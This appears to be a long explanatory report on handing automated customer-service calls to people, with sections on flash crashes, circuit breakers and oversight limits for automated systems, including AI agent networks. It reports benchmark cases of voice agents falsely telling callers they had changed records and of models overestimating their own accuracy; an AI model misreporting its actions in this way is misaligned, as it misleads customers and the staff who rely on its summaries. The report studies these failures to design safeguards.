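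The experiment also didn't measure how many handovers were needless or missed. Some of the low ratings for chats without a handover may come from customers who needed a person. But customers whose chats had no handover didn't come back more often than customers who had dealt only with people, so Wang and colleagues think the agent's manner is the more likely cause.

Voice benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent completes the task, so they give a rough estimate of *p*. In *τ-Voice*, the best voice agent completed 51 percent of 278 tasks with clear audio, and 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The language model GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks in text. With F at $4 and H at $6, an agent with a 51 percent chance of completing the task should try, while one with a 38 percent chance should transfer the call immediately. The voice models date from December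 2025 to February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

An average is a poor guide to a particular call, though. In *VAmoS Bench*, agents completed 66 percent of simple calls but only 52 percent of complex ones. Even the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario several times and found a median gap of 44 percentage points between the accuracy a system could reach at its best and the accuracy it achieved reliably.

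### When the machine is confidently wrong

A phone system can transfer a call to a person when the model's reported confidence is low, but this misses the calls where the model is confident and wrong. Suppose a model reports 95 percent confidence on 800 calls and is right on 640 of them. Because all 800 calls have the same score, any threshold would transfer either all of them or none, so it can't single out the 160 callers who get a wrong answer.

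DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that overconfidence was common among language models. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and let them either act or escalate. They inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and type of case. One model's average estimate was 97 percent, while average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 percent.

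A constant bias has the same effect as using the wrong threshold. If a phone agent overestimates its chances of success by 20 points, a threshold of 0.40 works like one of 0.20. A call with a true 25 percent chance of success then stays with the machine at an average cost of $7.50, instead of going to a person for $6.

The models also had different accuracy thresholds for acting rather than escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so when its accuracy was 91 percent. A business that switches models could therefore see its handover rate change sharply even if its instructions stay the same.

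A model that compares costs well still needs an estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to compare expected costs, it chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time if the prompt included that estimate. When they removed the estimate, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84 percent. These were written decisions rather than phone calls, but a phone agent needs an estimate too. The AT&T and Microsoft researchers used records of how earlier calls had ended, and a company can still do this for each type of request.

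A phone system can detect some confident mistakes without any estimate. In one *τ-Voice* call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" but had changed nothing. *VAmoS Bench* found at least 27 such mismatches between words and actions, across 10 of its 11 agents. Ordinary code could compare what the agent claims with the log of what it did, and transfer the call if they differ. This wouldn't catch a false statement about refund policy, which leaves no mismatch in the log.

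### Why a caller's request is different

A caller can ask for a person whatever the system's estimate of its own success. The AT&T customer who asked about a bill could tell that the conversation had gone wrong while the system was still collecting phone numbers. The caller may also have reasons that the system can't detect, such as a previous call about the same problem.

A company could still treat the request as one more piece of evidence and let the machine try again. This would sometimes save money, because some people ask for a person before saying what they want, and the machine might have helped them in a minute. But a caller who has just refused to deal with the machine is less likely to cooperate, so *p* falls and *F* rises. Another reason to grant the request, apart from cost and any legal right to a person, is that callers have no way to override the system's judgement if it can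 refuse.

Callers' requests can't replace all the other triggers for a handoff, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for help. A spoken request also works only if the machine understands it. In *τ-Voice*'s retail tasks, accents alone cut the agents' success rate by an average of 10 percentage points, although the accents came from synthetic voices. Callers who need a person because the agent can't understand them may therefore be unable to ask for one. Pressing zero avoids this problem, so voice agents should probably keep that option.

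## What happens after a call is handed over

Pressing zero helps a caller only if an employee is available who knows what has happened so far and has the authority to fix the problem. An employee who can see that a $300 charge is wrong but can refund only $50 has to transfer the caller again, perhaps into another queue.

### What has to travel with the call

An employee may be briefed before taking the call (a *warm transfer*) or receive it without any explanation (a *cold transfer*). When a person hands over the call, the briefing is usually a short conversation, but an automated phone agent can show it as text on the employee's screen.

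Take a caller who has booked the same hotel room twice by mistake. The machine cancels one booking, fails to arrange the refund and transfers the call. After a cold transfer, the employee has to ask who the caller is and what is wrong. If the caller says "I booked twice and only need one room", the employee may cancel the booking that is left. A briefing would save time and make that mistake less likely. It should tell the employee:

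- who the caller is, and whether the system has verified this;
- what the caller wants;
- what the system has tried, and what it has changed in the company's records;
- what it has told or promised the caller;
- why it transferred the call, and whether anything is urgent.

The list of changes should come from the software that made them, not from the language model's summary. If the phone agent wrongly confirms an address change to the caller, its summary for the employee may well contain the same error. The full transcript can help settle doubts, but few employees can read four minutes of conversation while a caller waits.

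A good briefing doesn't help an employee who can't act on it. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and cable companies, mentions company practices that leave staff in foreign call centres without adequate tools to resolve billing problems. It also quotes a customer who complained that the agents were just reading from a script. Complaints like this don't show how common the problem is. But a company that trusts a machine to make changes should be able to trust employees to reverse them, and it can avoid part of the problem by letting employees undo anything the machine did during the call.

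### When more callers need help than staff can take

Suppose a company has 20 employees who can each handle 12 calls an hour, or 240 in total. If its phone system receives 1,000 calls an hour and hands over 20 percent of them, the staff get 200 calls, which they can handle.

Then a fault raises the share to 30 percent, or 300 calls an hour. The queue grows by 60 callers an hour. Someone who joins after an hour has 60 people ahead, and since the staff take four calls a minute, the wait is 15 minutes. If engineers repair the fault after two hours, the staff have only 40 calls' worth of spare capacity an hour with which to clear the backlog:

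| Hours since the fault began | Callers waiting | Wait for a new caller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| 2 (fault repaired) | 120 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 80 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 40 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 0 | None |

A two-hour fault therefore causes five hours of queues. In practice some callers hang up, which shortens the queue, but many of them ring again later.

Cold transfers also reduce capacity. An employee who handles 12 calls an hour spends five minutes on each. If employees need another 90 seconds per call to find out what has happened, together they can handle only about 185 calls an hour, and the queue grows even when the machine is working normally.

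Human mistakes are mostly spread out because an employee's bad day affects only that employee's calls, but a faulty software update can affect every call at once. Power cuts and cancelled flights have a similar effect, since they bring in more calls and make them harder for the machine to handle. These machine failures often come when the company has the fewest spare staff. If 1,500 people an hour called during the fault and 30 percent needed a person, the queue would grow by 210 an hour, and after one hour a new caller would wait over 50 minutes.

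When the machine has a fault, a rule that leaves more calls with it during long queues, like the one in the previous section, can keep callers in a system that can't help them. This happens if the rule still uses an estimate of the machine's chance of success from before the fault. The company needs to update the estimate quickly or suspend the rule.

Handling 300 calls an hour without a growing queue would take 25 employees instead of 20. A company may not want to pay five extra people to be idle most of the time, but it can train staff from other departments to help. Offering to call customers back spares them the wait on hold, though it doesn't increase the number of calls the staff can handle.

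Switching the machine off would be far worse. All 1,000 callers would need a person, the queue would grow by 760 an hour, and someone who joined it after an hour would wait more than three hours. The company would need 84 employees to do without the machine. Once it has cut its staff to the number it needs when the machine works, it can no longer switch the machine off safely.

### What a containment target rewards

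A company that judges its phone system by the containment rate gives managers a reason to make human agents hard to reach. In the example, 800 of 1,000 calls an hour end without an agent, so containment is 80 percent. Suppose the company removes the option to press zero, and 50 of the 200 callers who wanted an agent give up. Containment rises to 85 percent, although the system solves no more problems than before. If each call handled by an agent costs $6, the company appears to save $300 an hour.

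Repeat calls also raise the containment rate. A caller with a billing error might go through the same menu and hang up three times, then reach an employee on the fourth call. The first three calls count as contained, so the rate is 75 percent even though the automated system never solved the problem.

The company could remove much of this incentive by counting problems instead of calls. It could record a failure whenever a caller asks for a person and doesn't reach one, or calls back about the same problem within a week. Managers could still manipulate these figures, for example by recording the second call as a new problem, so it helps to have outsiders make test calls.

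In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees how banks and lenders treat their customers, warned that chatbots can make it hard to reach a person. Its *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) was about text chatbots, but automated phone agents can fail in the same ways. It described "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful jargon or legal language "without an offramp to a human customer service representative", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Warns About Risks of Chatbot Use in Consumer Finance* (2023). Some bots respond only to particular words, and customers who do find a way to a person may face an unreasonable wait, according to CU Collaborate's *CFPB Says Chatbots Must Comply With Consumer Protection Laws*.

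The CFPB also warned that a bot may fail to recognise when customers are invoking their rights under federal law. This could happen when someone disputes a charge without using the legal term. The customer may then believe a dispute is under way when the bank has no record of one.

These findings describe risks and complaints but don't measure how often customers get stuck. About 98 million people, or 37 percent of the US population, used a financial institution's chatbot in 2022, according to the National Law Review, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them. The CFPB also cited a survey in which 78 percent of consumers turned to a person after automated service failed them. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) reports that the survey came from UJET, which sells contact-centre software and so has an interest in the result.

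### Why customers avoid starting with a bot

Customers who expect a poor handover may try to avoid the bot. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) studied this in online experiments that gave participants an incentive to choose well. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but less than they would have if their only aim had been to minimise their expected time.

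For example, suppose the queue for a person takes eight minutes. A bot takes two minutes and solves 60 percent of problems, and the remaining customers then join the same queue. Starting with the bot takes on average

2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 minutes

before the customer either has an answer or reaches a person. Someone who only wanted to save time would start with the bot. But four in ten customers who do so spend ten minutes instead of eight, and they have to explain the problem twice if the briefing is poor.

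The published version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, attributes much of the avoidance to a reluctance to deal with a gatekeeper, an imperfect first stage that customers may have to get through before they reach an expert. This reluctance doesn't depend on the gatekeeper being a machine, so a human receptionist who could solve only simple problems might also put people off. People used the chatbot even less when more was at stake and when the experiment made the difference between person and machine more realistic.

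Kagan and colleagues suggest telling customers which questions the bot can handle, and connecting them to a person faster when it fails. If the customers in the example waited two minutes after a failure instead of eight, starting with the bot would take 2.8 minutes on average and four minutes when the bot failed. Even then, it would be quicker than the direct queue.

Giving priority to callers transferred from the bot makes other callers wait longer. If every caller has to start with the bot, everyone in the queue has been transferred, so giving them priority achieves nothing. The experiments also can't show how large the effect would be among a bank's real customers, who may have dealt with its bot before.

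### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

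The bank reversed the 45 job cuts in August. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

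The bank's admissions show that it still needed the staff and that they had more work, but not that the bot caused the extra work or failed to answer calls. Both sides could have been right about the calls, because the bot may have handled 2,000 a week while the total grew by more than that.

But the reported drop of 2,000 calls a week is far too small to explain 45 job cuts. Full-time employees in Australia typically work 38 hours a week, so 45 of them work about 1,700 hours. To fill that time, each call would have to last 51 minutes, or 34 minutes if staff spent only two-thirds of their time on calls. The bank may have expected other savings. It said its assessment of staffing needs had been incomplete, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

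### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also changed its mind about human staff, but almost all the evidence comes from Klarna itself. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents works out at about 3,300 chats a month for each agent, or nearly 20 an hour. A person could manage that only if they handled several chats at once or many were very short. So the figure depends heavily on how Klarna counted, and it doesn't show that the assistant could replace 700 people on difficult cases.

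In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible schedules and said customers should always be able to reach a person. It kept its automated assistant and continued to report savings from it, so the change is evidence that Klarna found it had cut human service too far, but not that automation had failed. Unlike Commonwealth Bank, Klarna didn't have to defend its staffing figures before a tribunal.

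### The legal right to reach a person

Spain has a broad legal right to reach a person, while the European Union has a narrower one for financial services. In the United States, a Senate bill and a set of FCC rules are still proposals. In late 2026 they compare as follows:

| Measure | Status | Who must comply | Right | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | In force, with a year to adapt | Providers of basic services, and large companies | A person, at any point in a phone or online contact | Three minutes for 95 percent of requests |
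| US, Senate bill S. 2495 | In committee | Businesses in general, with exceptions | Transfer from an AI system or foreign employee to a person in the US | "Immediate" transfer |
| US, FCC proposal | Comment period over | Phone, cable and satellite TV companies | Transfer from a foreign call centre to one in the US | No longer than for calls sent straight to a US centre |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Applies since June 19, 2026 | Firms selling financial services online | A person before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | None |

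Spain's *Ley 10/2025* took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026, to comply, according to KPMG (2026). The law covers suppliers of water, gas and electricity, passenger transport and postal services, regardless of their size (BOE, 2025). It also covers other consumer businesses if they or their corporate group have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules for their own industries first, and the law fills any gaps.

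A company may use a bot, but not as the only way to get help. The bot has to offer the option of speaking to a person in its main menu and throughout the conversation. A caller who is dissatisfied with the employee can ask for a supervisor or a quality department. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may instead call back the same working day. The company can't end a call because the wait is too long.

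The Spanish law also requires companies to pass information between departments and train the staff who answer. If a case needs further action, they must give the customer a reference to track its progress. The law does not guarantee that the first employee can approve a refund, but companies must answer billing complaints within five days and resolve most other cases within 15 working days.

The time limit is unclear because the law requires companies to answer 95 percent of requests for a person "on average" within three minutes, which mixes an average wait with a share of callers. If 90 callers wait one minute and ten wait 15, the average wait is 2.4 minutes, but only 90 percent of the callers get through in time. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026) describes the target as a share of at least 95 percent, which is the stricter and probably more sensible reading.

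Even on that reading, a company can have serious failures and still comply over a year. In the earlier example, about 1,080 callers wait more than three minutes because of the two-hour fault. If the call centre hands over 200 calls an hour, ten hours a day, all year, the 5 percent allowance is 36,500 calls, so the company could have more than 30 such faults a year and still meet the target, provided it answered promptly the rest of the time. An annual audit would check whether the company's measurements were accurate but might not draw attention to these faults, which a separate limit on the longest wait would catch.

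Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act on July 29, 2025. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee that day as the last action. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

TCPAWorld's *Talk to a Human or Pay the Price* (2025) describes a proposal that would require businesses to tell customers at the start of a contact if they are dealing with an AI system or someone outside the United States, and to transfer them to a person in the country on request. Businesses would have to certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission each year, and the commission could exempt certain kinds of business. An "immediate" transfer could still leave the caller in a long queue unless the commission's rules defined when a transfer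 was complete.

Industry critics say the bill could discourage useful technology. An executive at UJET argued in Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans’ Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service* that the real problem is outdated systems that don't share information. UJET sells an alternative to those systems, but the point about information is sound because a right to speak to a person doesn't ensure that the person knows anything about the call.

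The FCC has proposed requiring companies to disclose when a foreign call centre is handling a call and to transfer the caller to a US centre on request. It has also asked whether to cap the share of calls that companies handle abroad at 30 percent. The FCC adopted the proposal in March 2026, and the period for replies to comments ended on June 22, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Public Notice Announcing Comment Dates for Customer Service Call Centers* (2026).

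The proposal concerns where staff are, and the FCC says it isn't seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, so the proposal would do little for a caller stuck with a bot. A company might even be able to meet a cap on calls handled abroad by giving more of them to a bot.

US cable companies must answer calls, including transferred calls, within 30 seconds at least 90 percent of the time in each quarter. But this standard applies only under normal conditions, so it may not protect callers during a major fault, when they are most likely to need a person.

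The US Chamber of Commerce objects that restricting foreign call centres would make overnight and emergency service more expensive and less reliable, and could lead to shorter opening hours and longer waits. It also argues that the FCC lacks the authority to adopt the rules. The law firm Steptoe expects substantial compliance costs, according to *Press 1 for America*. These objections mainly concern the requirement that staff be in the United States. A right to reach a person in any country would cost less, though companies would still need enough staff for busy hours.

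The EU directive on financial services gives customers a right to human help when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The European Commission planned to propose a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, in the last quarter of 2026, and a wider right to human contact is among the ideas under discussion. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any such right, so it is unlikely to apply for several years.

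## When events move faster than people can act

An employee can take over a phone call halfway through a sentence, but some share prices collapse and recover before anyone could notice, so nobody can override the system while this is happening. People can only set limits beforehand or let an automated rule respond first.

### Crashes shorter than a second

On November 4, 2009, shares in the bond insurer Ambac lost 14 percent of their value in 25 milliseconds. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found this crash by searching share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves. A fall counted if the price dropped at least ten times before rising, and lost more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds. The same test in reverse identified sudden rises. The search found 18,520 sudden falls and rises, or about 14 per trading day across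 all the stocks.

About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

The mix of event sizes also changed with duration. Among events lasting a second or more, sizes closely followed a power law, a pattern in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. When Johnson and colleagues lowered the minimum duration to include shorter events, sizes began to depart from this pattern once the minimum fell below about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes.

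Johnson and colleagues link these figures to human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and respond. People and machines both influence prices over periods longer than a second, but over shorter periods machines increasingly act alone. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people respond faster to crashes because most traders own shares and see a fall as a danger.

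A simple model offers a reason why machines alone might produce more extreme moves. *N* trading programs choose among *S* possible strategies, each a way of responding to recent prices. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *S* is small and many programs end up using the same strategy and trading in the same direction. If nearly all of them trade at every step, the typical size of a price move is

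at least N / √(3S), when programs greatly outnumber strategies

about √N × √(1 − N/S), when strategies outnumber programs

With 1,000 programs and 16 strategies, the typical move is at least 144 units. With 2,048 strategies it is about 23.

The model fits the data, but the data don't identify who made the trades. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that testing their explanation against other explanations may require that information. Yet the title of the version published a year later, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), states the link with human limits as a finding.

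### Explanations that don't depend on human speed

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame American trading rules. They used the same definition of an event and studied 5,140 cases from four very volatile months in 2008 and 2010. About 68 percent came from *intermarket sweep orders*, which a trader can send to one exchange for immediate execution even if another has a better price. The trader must also send orders to trade at the best displayed prices elsewhere, but the rules don't protect offers behind those.

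Suppose a trader wants to sell 5,000 shares. Exchanges A and B each have buyers for 300 shares at $50.00. B also has buyers for another 5,000 at $49.95, while the remaining bids at A are scattered down to $49.50. The trader can sell 300 shares at B and send the other 4,700 to A, where the price falls 1 percent, even though buyers at B would have paid at least $49.95 a share for all 5,000.

On October 7, 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to their earlier price. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

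Johnson and colleagues argued that a faulty rule about crashes couldn't be the whole explanation, because spikes were about as common as crashes. Sweep orders could still be the cause, since they can push prices in either direction. But Golub and colleagues left 28 percent of their events unclassified and didn't explain why the mix of sizes changes for events shorter than a second. They suspect that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within milliseconds, send most of the sweep orders. Both groups blame fast machines and disagree mainly about how the crashes happen.

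Later research puts less weight on interactions between machines. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of events. A person could have sent such an order. About a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after the next trade, but fewer than 40 percent recovered completely within 100 trades.

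In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 events across 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and 1,461 across 100 in 2021. The 2021 figure includes 444 in American Airlines on January 28 alone, when investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. In both years, most events came soon after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4:00 p.m.

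The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the typical event began, and the largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that traders cancel orders, which leaves gaps in the order book, and the next market order then moves the price across one of those gaps. Both people and programs can cause such jumps. But the researchers didn't have the full order book, so they inferred the gaps instead of observing them.

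A crash may also happen when nobody expects it. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) models traders who all believe that a mini-flash crash is impossible but can together cause one by underestimating how far their combined trading moves the price.

Thin order books are probably the best-supported explanation for many of these events, although the change in pattern below a second may have another cause. To prevent crashes, regulators could restrict sweep orders if those are to blame, but that would do little about gaps that open when traders cancel ordinary orders. Whatever the cause, a crash has usually ended by the time a person spots it one second later.

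### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

A much larger crash lasted long enough for people to see it. The main official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Together with records from the futures exchange CME, it gives roughly this sequence, in New York time:

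| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2:30 p.m. | Bad economic news from Europe makes trading volatile, and buyers become scarce |
| 2:32 | A large investor starts a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | Futures fall steeply, and the fall spreads to shares |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses futures trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures begin to recover |
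| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach their low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at one cent |
| About 3:00 | Most prices have largely recovered |

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 9 percent below its opening level. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trip, because its first threshold was then a fall of 10 percent.

Mother Jones (2010), which quotes the joint report, identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas. The firm's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in buyers who would hold the contracts.

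The 9 percent limit was a poor safeguard because it was tied to trading volume, which can rise without more people wanting to own the contracts. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400. Citigroup's algorithm in 2022 set its pace by normal volume instead, which slowed the mistaken sale.

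The fall spread because some market makers who had bought futures sold shares to protect themselves, as *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes. Futures fell much faster just before the pause. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, said they dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about 500 milliseconds. According to a CME letter on the SEC's website, the last 6 points took only 5 milliseconds, as stop-loss orders took effect. During those 5 milliseconds, the price fell nearly 90 times as fast as in the rest of the half-second.

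CME's system paused trading for five seconds when it detected this chain of stop-loss orders. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match any. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. CME was defending its own safeguard, and prices might have turned anyway, but the timing supports the claim. Five seconds is long enough for a program to send new bids or for a trader already watching to cancel an order, but too short to find out why the market is falling.

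Many other firms had set their programs to stop trading after large price moves, which gave staff more time to assess the situation. These pauses protected the firms but hurt the market by removing buyers.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares. Its rules allowed it to switch from automatic trading to a manual auction for up to a minute or two, so that a market maker could look for buyers. Other exchanges didn't have to slow down. According to CME Group's review of the day, orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers, where Procter & Gamble and Accenture kept falling while futures rose. The Accenture trade at one cent came more than two minutes after futures had resumed. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, and regulators adopted price bands for individual stocks.

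### The dispute over what caused it

According to the joint report, the large sale triggered the fall and rapid reselling by high-frequency traders made it worse. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says there was "no one culprit" and also points to the European news and the shortage of buyers.

The data company Nanex, whose definition of mini-crashes the studies above used, disagreed. According to Golub and colleagues' summary of its analysis, a flood of quotes and delays in the New York exchange's data helped set off the crash. Nanex also found that the 75,000-contract program waited for buyers to accept its price instead of pushing the price down, and that it sold most of its contracts after the market hit its low. If so, the program can't have been the only cause, though its earlier sales may still have unsettled a weak market.

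US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. His conviction doesn't establish how much those orders contributed to the crash.

These causes could all have acted together. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* takes this view, arguing that the investor, the broker, the market makers and the exchanges were all at fault on a day that was already uncertain. It adds that most traders watched only the combined price feed and so didn't notice that trading had frozen in some places.

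According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, staff published preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30, nearly five months after the crash. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that an official review of a sudden price swing in US government bonds on October 15, 2014, found no clear single cause. A safeguard that depends on knowing the cause would therefore have been useless on either day.

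### How fast the damage builds up

A system can act thousands of times a second and leave people plenty of time to intervene. Suppose a faulty bidding program enters 1,000 ad auctions a second and wastes a hundredth of a cent on each. It loses 10 cents a second, so it takes nearly 14 hours to lose $5,000. A faulty trading program that sends one order a minute and loses $2,000 on each passes $5,000 with its third order, two minutes after the first. People have far less time to stop the trading program, even though the bidding program acts 60,000 times as often.

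The three systems differ less in the speed of their actions than in how long people have before the damage becomes serious:

| System | One action | Time in which the damage built up | Chance for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Microseconds to milliseconds | 25 milliseconds (Ambac, 2009) | None |
| Stock trading | Microseconds to milliseconds | About 4½ minutes (futures, 2010) | Enough to stop a program, not to explain the fall |
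| Ad bidding | Usually well under a second per auction | About six hours (Meta, 2023) | Good, if an alarm wakes someone |
| Phone support | A few seconds per turn | One sentence for one caller, hours for a fault that affects many | Depends on who notices |

Knight Capital's router sent about 1,500 trades a second, yet its staff had 45 minutes in which disconnecting it would have reduced the loss.

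An automated phone agent speaks no faster than a person, but it is hard to supervise because it can hold hundreds of conversations at once. If it takes 1,000 calls an hour and gives 5 percent of callers wrong advice that costs them $50 each, the callers lose $2,500 an hour. An employee listening to one call at a time would hear about 12 five-minute calls an hour and would have about an even chance of missing every bad one. A faster stop button wouldn't help, because the problem is the number of calls.

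Average losses can also lead people to overestimate how much time they have to act. In the 2010 crash, anyone who had estimated the time left from the fall over the previous minute would have been far too optimistic, because prices fell much faster in the final 5 milliseconds. A limit based on average losses needs a margin for this kind of acceleration.

### Buying time with automatic rules

An automatic stop acts first and lets people diagnose the problem afterwards. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a rule the exchange now also uses, which responds when a price moves too far within a set time. Depending on the order involved, the system either cancels that order and keeps the market open or briefly pauses trading. A pause in a futures contract also pauses the options linked to it, which avoids some of the trouble of 2010, when one exchange slowed down and others carried on.

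Choosing how long a stop should last is difficult. A program inside one firm can stay off until an employee restarts it. If an exchange halted trading until an employee restarted it after every half-second drop, single clumsy orders would repeatedly close markets. A five-second pause does much less harm, but programs rather than people then provide most of the response.

**A limit on rate or exposure** slows the damage enough for people to intervene. Suppose a trading firm can bear a loss of $2 million, expects that a bad position might lose 5 percent before staff can close it, and needs ten minutes to intervene. It can let a program build up positions worth $40 million in that time, or $4 million a minute. But the limit also slows trades that the firm has good reason to make quickly. A $30 million hedge would take seven and a half minutes to build while the price moves.

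An exchange can deliberately delay every order by the same amount. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which reduces the advantage of the fastest traders but is too short for a person to act. A ten-second delay would let an attentive trader cancel an obvious mistake. But market makers would have to commit to prices ten seconds ahead, and they would cover the risk by paying sellers less and charging buyers more.

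Delays work better for actions that are rare and can wait. A phone agent could promise a $500 refund within the hour, giving an employee time to check it. An ad auction can't wait because the page is already loading, but a large increase in a campaign's budget can.

**Periodic batch auctions** work like the reopening auction after a halt, but the exchange holds them all day, perhaps every tenth of a second. Arriving a microsecond earlier no longer brings an advantage, and the exchange matches a large sell order against all the bids from that interval together instead of one after another. But traders have to wait to learn whether they have traded and at what price, and hedging becomes riskier if two exchanges hold their auctions at different moments.

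Collecting stock orders into batches a tenth of a second long still leaves too little time for human judgement, and if few buyers arrive in that time, the price will fall anyway. Batches lasting several minutes would give people time to decide, but investors could no longer trade immediately.

Regulators could also remove a cause of crashes instead of slowing the market. Golub and colleagues suggest that regulators consider banning sweep orders. Protecting every order on every exchange would prevent crashes like the one in the earlier example, but the researchers expect this to be very costly and complicated, and traders could cancel the protected orders before anyone could trade against them.

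### Limits that people set in advance

Someone has to choose the numbers for all these rules. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) compares ways of setting a *safety envelope*, the range within which a machine may act freely.

The strongest safeguards are those proven to work. For example, a self-driving car can keep far enough behind the next car to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys a full set of such rules, none will collide. Proving this requires exact knowledge of how the system behaves, which nobody has for a market.

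An exchange's circuit breaker is a cruder limit. It doesn't take into account why prices move, so it can miss a dangerous event or halt trading during a harmless one.

Manheim proposes a middle course in which the limits change with conditions but people need to revise them only occasionally. Software monitors for signs that the situation has changed, and stops or restricts the machine until someone has reviewed the evidence. For example, a program that bans propaganda accounts could stop learning from new data if the accounts suddenly behaved differently, in case an attacker was trying to manipulate it into banning innocent users. People would then investigate at their own pace, without having to approve each ban.

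In ad bidding, a similar system could tighten a spending limit when click prices and sales stop moving together, and prompt a manager to check. It would still miss faults that don't affect the figures it monitors. It would also need regular review, which Citigroup's loosened price control didn't get. In 2018, Manheim knew of no existing system of the proposed kind and expected it to make machines only marginally safer.

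### Circuit breakers for AI agents

AI agents that hire, pay and instruct one another could create the same problem outside financial markets. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes running large networks of agents inside a controlled market with circuit breakers. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

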